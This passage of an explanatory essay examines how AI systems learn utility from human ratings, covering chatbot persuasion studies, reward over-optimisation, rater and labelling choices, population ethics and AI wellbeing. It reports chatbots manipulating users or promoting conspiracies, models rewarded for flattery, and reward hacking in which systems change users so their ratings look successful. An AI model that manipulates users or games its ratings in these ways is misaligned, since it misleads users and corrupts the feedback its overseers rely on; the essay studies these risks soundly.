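Covert persuasion had much less effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*,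 also finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have carried over to the real world.

These results are some evidence that a chatbot won't covertly change its users' political views, but they are weaker evidence about a system that maximises ratings. The covert chatbot followed an instruction and could act only when one policy came up, whereas a system trained on satisfaction can influence users in every conversation and learns from what worked.

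People can also choose and rate wrongly without any lasting change in what they want. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual investment funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people who chose correctly by almost 30 percentage points. A model trained on those choices would learn that many people prefer the worse fund.

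Bob's case is plausible too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that a person was unsure about. Both kinds of chatbot persuaded people. People rated the chatbots that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the ones that debunked it, so training on such ratings would reward promoting conspiracies. Telling the chatbots to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

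One might therefore count changes of mind that come from persuasion and disregard those that come from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to bypass that process. The distinction is sensible, but a developer can't apply it using ratings alone, because people in the Hackenburg experiments rarely noticed when a chatbot's claims were false.

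### Caution, limits, fresh labels and audits

Developers can make the system more cautious where its estimates are uncertain by shrinking those estimates, which an expected-utility calculation requires anyway. Some developers go further by training several reward models and favouring answers that all of them score well. A utilitarian might object that this undervalues risky options with a high expected value, but it is reasonable if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. This method fails when all the models share an error. For example, models trained on the same thumbs-up ratings would probably all score flattery highly.

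Limits on optimisation help with errors that nobody has identified. In the example with the software fault, the council does better by comparing 100 plans than 1,000, but if there is no fault, it loses about 0.4 of true utility by comparing fewer. Gao and colleagues found that penalising distance from the starting model worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. For heavy-tailed errors, a cap on the score is more useful than a cap on distance, and a wellbeing predictor whose output stays between 0 and 10 already has a capped score.

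Fresh labels address errors that appear only once optimisation has started, because people can then rate the strange answers the system now favours. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less. But new labels don't protect against a system that has changed its users. If someone asks Bob again after his conversion, he will approve of the conspiracy theories, and his new labels will make the system look successful.

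Audits are the most promising of these remedies, provided they use measures that the system was not trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a finished system with new human judgments and prompts designed to expose faults. The GPT-4o trial shows that new judgments are not enough if they are the same kind as the training labels. A council that chose a plan by predicted life satisfaction could check sleep, visits to the doctor and how many people move away. It should look at some of these measures only after choosing, because if it tried fifty plans and kept the one with the best sleep figures, those figures would be too optimistic as well.

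Developers can detect changes in preferences by keeping a random group of people away from the system and comparing them with its users, much as Velez and colleagues did with an unmodified chatbot. Suppose Tom and others who used a council app for a year now rate the traffic at −2, while similar residents without the app still rate it at −8. The comparison shows that the app changed how people judge the traffic, but not which rating the council should use.

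## Which moral choices are made in assembling the training data?

Choosing between two of Tom's ratings is a moral decision, and a developer can't avoid it by measuring Tom more carefully. Many similar decisions come earlier, when someone plans what data to collect. They are easy to miss because they look like details of survey design.

### Who gives the labels

A well-known preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that the public version doesn't show who made which choice. Without that information, nobody can use the dataset to find out whether other annotators would have produced a different reward model.

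*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collects ratings from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small LLaMA model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, so some of these differences may come from what people talked about.

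Kirk and colleagues then simulated the consequences for users. They drew a group of participants at random, let it choose one model for everybody, and calculated how highly other people had rated that model. In the American data, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white people tended to choose models that the population rated higher on average but non-white people rated lower. On those figures, someone who wanted only the highest average rating would have to prefer the all-white group. The case for a representative group must then rest on fairness, or on doubt that the ratings measure wellbeing. Even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45 per cent of comparisons with up to three others.

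Balancing a panel by country is not enough. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a study of 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, found that age divided opinions of chatbots more than any other demographic characteristic.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how the choice of raters affects a trained model. They had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, varying only the group. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Answers were more emotionally aware when the ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives, and from white rather than Black raters. The differences were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

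"Less toxic" here means rated less toxic by GPT-4o mini. Its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time. But men in the study rated the same answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, so the ratings depend partly on who is chosen to give them.

### What they judge

Some developers tell raters what a good answer is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset labelled by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions. Its labelling guide required them to penalise answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. PRISM's participants had no such guidance and decided for themselves what "good" meant. Labels from the two projects may look alike, but those in HelpSteer3-Preference also reflect the developer's view of quality.

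Writing other instructions means choosing between theories of utility. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Bentham, asked how pleasant a scenario was because they took wellbeing to depend especially on pleasure and pain. Raters may also have to answer for others, like the people who judged which video most viewers would enjoy. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, Britain, India, South Africa and the United States how important it is to follow their own preferences and, separately, social or cultural expectations. When the two conflicted, the language models it tested allowed the personal preference in 0.8 to 34.2 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

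The experiments by Ali and colleagues also isolate the effect of the question participants were asked, because each participant rated the same answers for toxicity and for emotional awareness. Training on the emotional awareness ratings reduced toxicity about 40 per cent less than training on the toxicity ratings did. The two ratings overlap but don't measure the same thing. Among the answers that participants considered emotionally aware, they rated 21 per cent as toxic.

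The answer format matters too. When Ali and colleagues replaced the five-point toxicity scale with a yes-or-no answer, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

### Which options they see

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers for raters to choose from, raters can't express a preference for a faith-based one, however many of them have it.

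Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose between answers that expressed different values. People differed widely within each country. Yet 21 language models, answering the same prompts in English, nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, the chance that at least one expressed traditional values averaged only 15 per cent.

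The researchers remedied this by prompting one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which raised the 15 per cent to 60. They then tested whether the varied answers changed how well a model could learn a particular set of values, such as traditional ones. They kept the PRISM prompts and the method of labelling, and changed only the answers. With independently written answers from 21 models, the trained models expressed the chosen values more strongly than the original model about half the time, as they would by chance. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, they did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

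In that test a language model did the labelling, with an accuracy of 78 to 86 per cent, so the results show what training can pick up, not what people want. They are still strong evidence, because the same imperfect labeller judged every version. Zhang and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, using varied answers. But the instruction leaves the model to determine which values count as diverse, which is a moral choice. The council also makes a moral choice when it draws up the plans for residents to compare. If nobody puts a bus lane on the list, the data can't show that Tom would have preferred one.

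### Which answers the developer discards

People disagreed about 85 per cent of the answers that Ali and colleagues showed them. A developer can keep that disagreement, average it or throw it away. Ali and colleagues trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings.

| What the developer keeps | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
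| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The last figure is hard to interpret because full agreement leaves only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, so the model may have learned little because it had little data. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both leave one rating per answer. The choice between keeping every rating and keeping only the majority's, which most people would consider a technicality, made a difference of 0.084, more than twice the gap between training on women's and men's ratings.

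Hendrycks and colleagues discarded disputed scenarios, as is common. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the cases in which a utilitarian would most want help. A proposal to close a street would probably be one of the discarded cases.

Averages can also hide disagreement. An answer that five people all rate 3 has the same average as one rated 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, which some people love and others strongly dislike. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the dataset HelpSteer2 at first included only the average of five annotators' scores, and its developers later released the individual ones. The paper also criticises evaluations that force a single winner when people are divided or have no preference. When Petrova and colleagues allowed ties, people declared one in 65 per cent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, against 10 per cent when choosing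 an overall winner. A forced choice would have turned most of those ties into apparent preferences.

### How far ahead they look

PRISM participants rated answers as soon as they read them. Kirk and colleagues warn that such preferences can be short-sighted, for example when people want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. PRISM can't show how large the problem is, because nobody asked the participants about the same answers again months later. The timing would matter for the street as well. Tom will be annoyed by the new traffic in the first week of a closure, but after a year he may have got used to it, or moved away and dropped out of the survey.

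Developers also decide how much later outcomes count. Lambert and colleagues explain that systems which learn by trial and error typically multiply a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If each step is a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for 8 per cent of the same benefit today when γ is 0.95, and about 60 per cent when γ is 0.99. An engineer may choose a value of γ because it makes training run smoothly, but in a utilitarian sum that value sets how much the welfare of people who live later counts.

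### Those who give no labels

The utilitarian sum covers everyone an action affects, but a model can learn only from those who provide labels, which infants, animals and future people cannot do. Adults can provide labels on their behalf, but those labels record how much adults care about a baby or a dog, which may be more or less than the baby or dog has at stake.

Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, write that a direct comparison of welfare would require choosing a theory of welfare, such as pleasure or satisfied desire, and deciding how far apart an animal's best and worst states are on a human scale. Treating every creature's range as equal is simple, but some creatures may be capable of more intense experiences than others. Stand-ins such as the number of neurons are unreliable for many purposes.

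Rough answers can be good enough. In one of Fischer and Sebo's examples, a dog called Rob has a severed artery and a man called Jeff has a paper cut. Suppose the injury lowers Rob's welfare by 90 per cent of his welfare range, and the cut lowers Jeff's by 1 per cent of his. Rob has more at stake as long as his range is more than a ninetieth of Jeff's. Fischer and Sebo recommend sensitivity analyses of this sort, which vary an uncertain number to see whether the decision changes. The method wouldn't settle a closer case, such as a dog's boredom against its owner's inconvenience.

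### When the action decides who exists

Many policies affect how many people will exist in the future, which raises a further problem. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a few plausible principles at once. The simplest theorem has four principles. Here is an example with four populations, where utility is how well a person's whole life goes and a life with utility above zero is worth living.

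| Population | People and utility | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
| B | 1,000 at 91 and 99,000 at 1 | 190,000 | 1.9 |
| C | 100,000 at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| D | 100,000 at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

1. B is at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
2. C is at least as good as B, because it removes a large inequality. The 1,000 best-off people lose 89 each, but the 99,000 worst-off gain 1 each. (The principle says only that such a loss is acceptable if enough people gain. Suppose 99,000 is enough.)
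3. D is better than C, because it has the same number of people and all of them are better off.
4. A is at least as good as D, because a population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The first three principles imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. Someone who adds up utility has to reject the fourth principle and accept that enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who maximises average utility has to reject the first principle instead.

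Eckersley argues that learning from people does not avoid the problem. If most people accept all four principles, their choices will form a cycle, and a reward model's scores will then depend on how often each pair appears in the data. If the developer collects very few comparisons of A with D, the scores rise from A to D, as the Repugnant Conclusion implies.

Pooling the preferences of living people may introduce another bias. Eckersley notes that it could lead to a "dictatorship of the present", a ranking of policies that ignores everything beyond some point in the future.

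His remedy is to let a system be uncertain. It could leave some pairs of populations unranked, but it would have to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, since any three determine the fourth. Or it could give each ranking a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. With n principles in a circle, at least one must be 1/n or more.

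A utilitarian can reply that the theorem only shows that one of the principles is false, and some philosophers defend the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much. But a health service that divides its budget between fertility treatment and care for the elderly must eventually make the comparison. Eckersley suggests asking a human, choosing at random or searching for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal.

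### Do AI systems count?

AI systems can give labels, but it is unclear whether they have any wellbeing to report. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model transcripts of two conversations, as if it had taken part in both, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such choices, they fitted a utility to each type of conversation, using the bell-curve method others had used to find exchange rates between lives. They also estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences.

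Coding scored +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules −1.63. The models could end conversations, and tended to end those with low scores. Ren and colleagues say that today's systems robustly behave as though they had wellbeing, but are not necessarily conscious.

In *Do bots feel bad?* (October 2026), Williams assesses this study and two others. He accepts that the models' choices are fairly coherent and that researchers can predict them from activity inside the models. But he argues that the evidence doesn't distinguish pleasure from a preference, a judgment that something is good, or an actor's grasp of how a character feels. For example, a model may have learned that some requests are inappropriate, and this alone could lead it both to end the conversation and to report being sad. The link between low scores and ending conversations was also much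 weaker in some models than in others.

Williams suggests better tests. Researchers could change the internal activity that predicts a low score, keep the conversation the same, and see whether the model still ends it. They could also test whether models try to prolong good experiences, or act to change their own state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. One of the other studies, by researchers at Anthropic, found that a model uses the same internal patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of the user or a character in a story, which is some evidence against the model having feelings.

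These objections apply mainly to utility as pleasure. If utility means satisfied preference, coherent choices are much closer to the right kind of evidence, as they were for Ann and Ben. The definition of pleasure matters too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), an earlier philosophical paper with the same title, argues that AI agents built on language models probably have no pleasure if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, but may have some if it is an attitude towards an experience. So a developer who defines utility as satisfied preference, perhaps only because preferences are easy to collect, also makes it easier for AI systems to be included in the total. That doesn't settle how much they would count, because the −1.63 is in units fitted to AI systems' own choices and nobody knows how to add it to Tom's −8.

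### Concealed or open choices

Critics object that training data makes contested choices look like measurements. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that the problem begins with the choice of questions, because selecting a few from infinitely many possible comparisons requires a theory of what people value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, but must already understand integrity to see that the question is relevant. Edelman and colleagues want researchers to acknowledge this reliance on theory instead of treating preferences as neutral between theories. Lambert and colleagues add that developers have rarely released their reward models, so outsiders can't examine the stage at which values enter the system.

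Defenders can accept most of this and reply that every method requires such choices. Bentham decided whose pleasures to count without collecting any data, and a councillor who relies on instinct makes the same choices without writing them down. With a learned model, other people can inspect the data, change the weights and train it again. Ali and colleagues did this when they measured the effect of one decision after another.

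Published labelling rules would support the defenders if an outsider could use them to repeat the work. The rules would have to include the wording of questions, the source of the options and the reasons for discarding answers. PRISM comes fairly close to this standard. The critics' best example is a company that publishes only a model's final scores.

Sensitivity tests can show how much a hidden choice matters. The council could train a small reward model on its residents' answers, then change one decision at a time. With five decisions and two alternatives for each, that takes 11 training runs, or 243 to try every combination. If closing the street ranks first in every run, the council has little reason to worry about how it handled ties. If the result changes when parents answer for their children, whether to count children this way is a moral question the council has to settle openly.

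A vote could settle some of these questions, but somebody has to decide who votes, and those who provide no labels can't vote either. It would help them if a named person decided how much their welfare counts, gave reasons and could be overruled. If nobody at the council can say who left the children out, the critics are right about that calculation, even if all its data are public.
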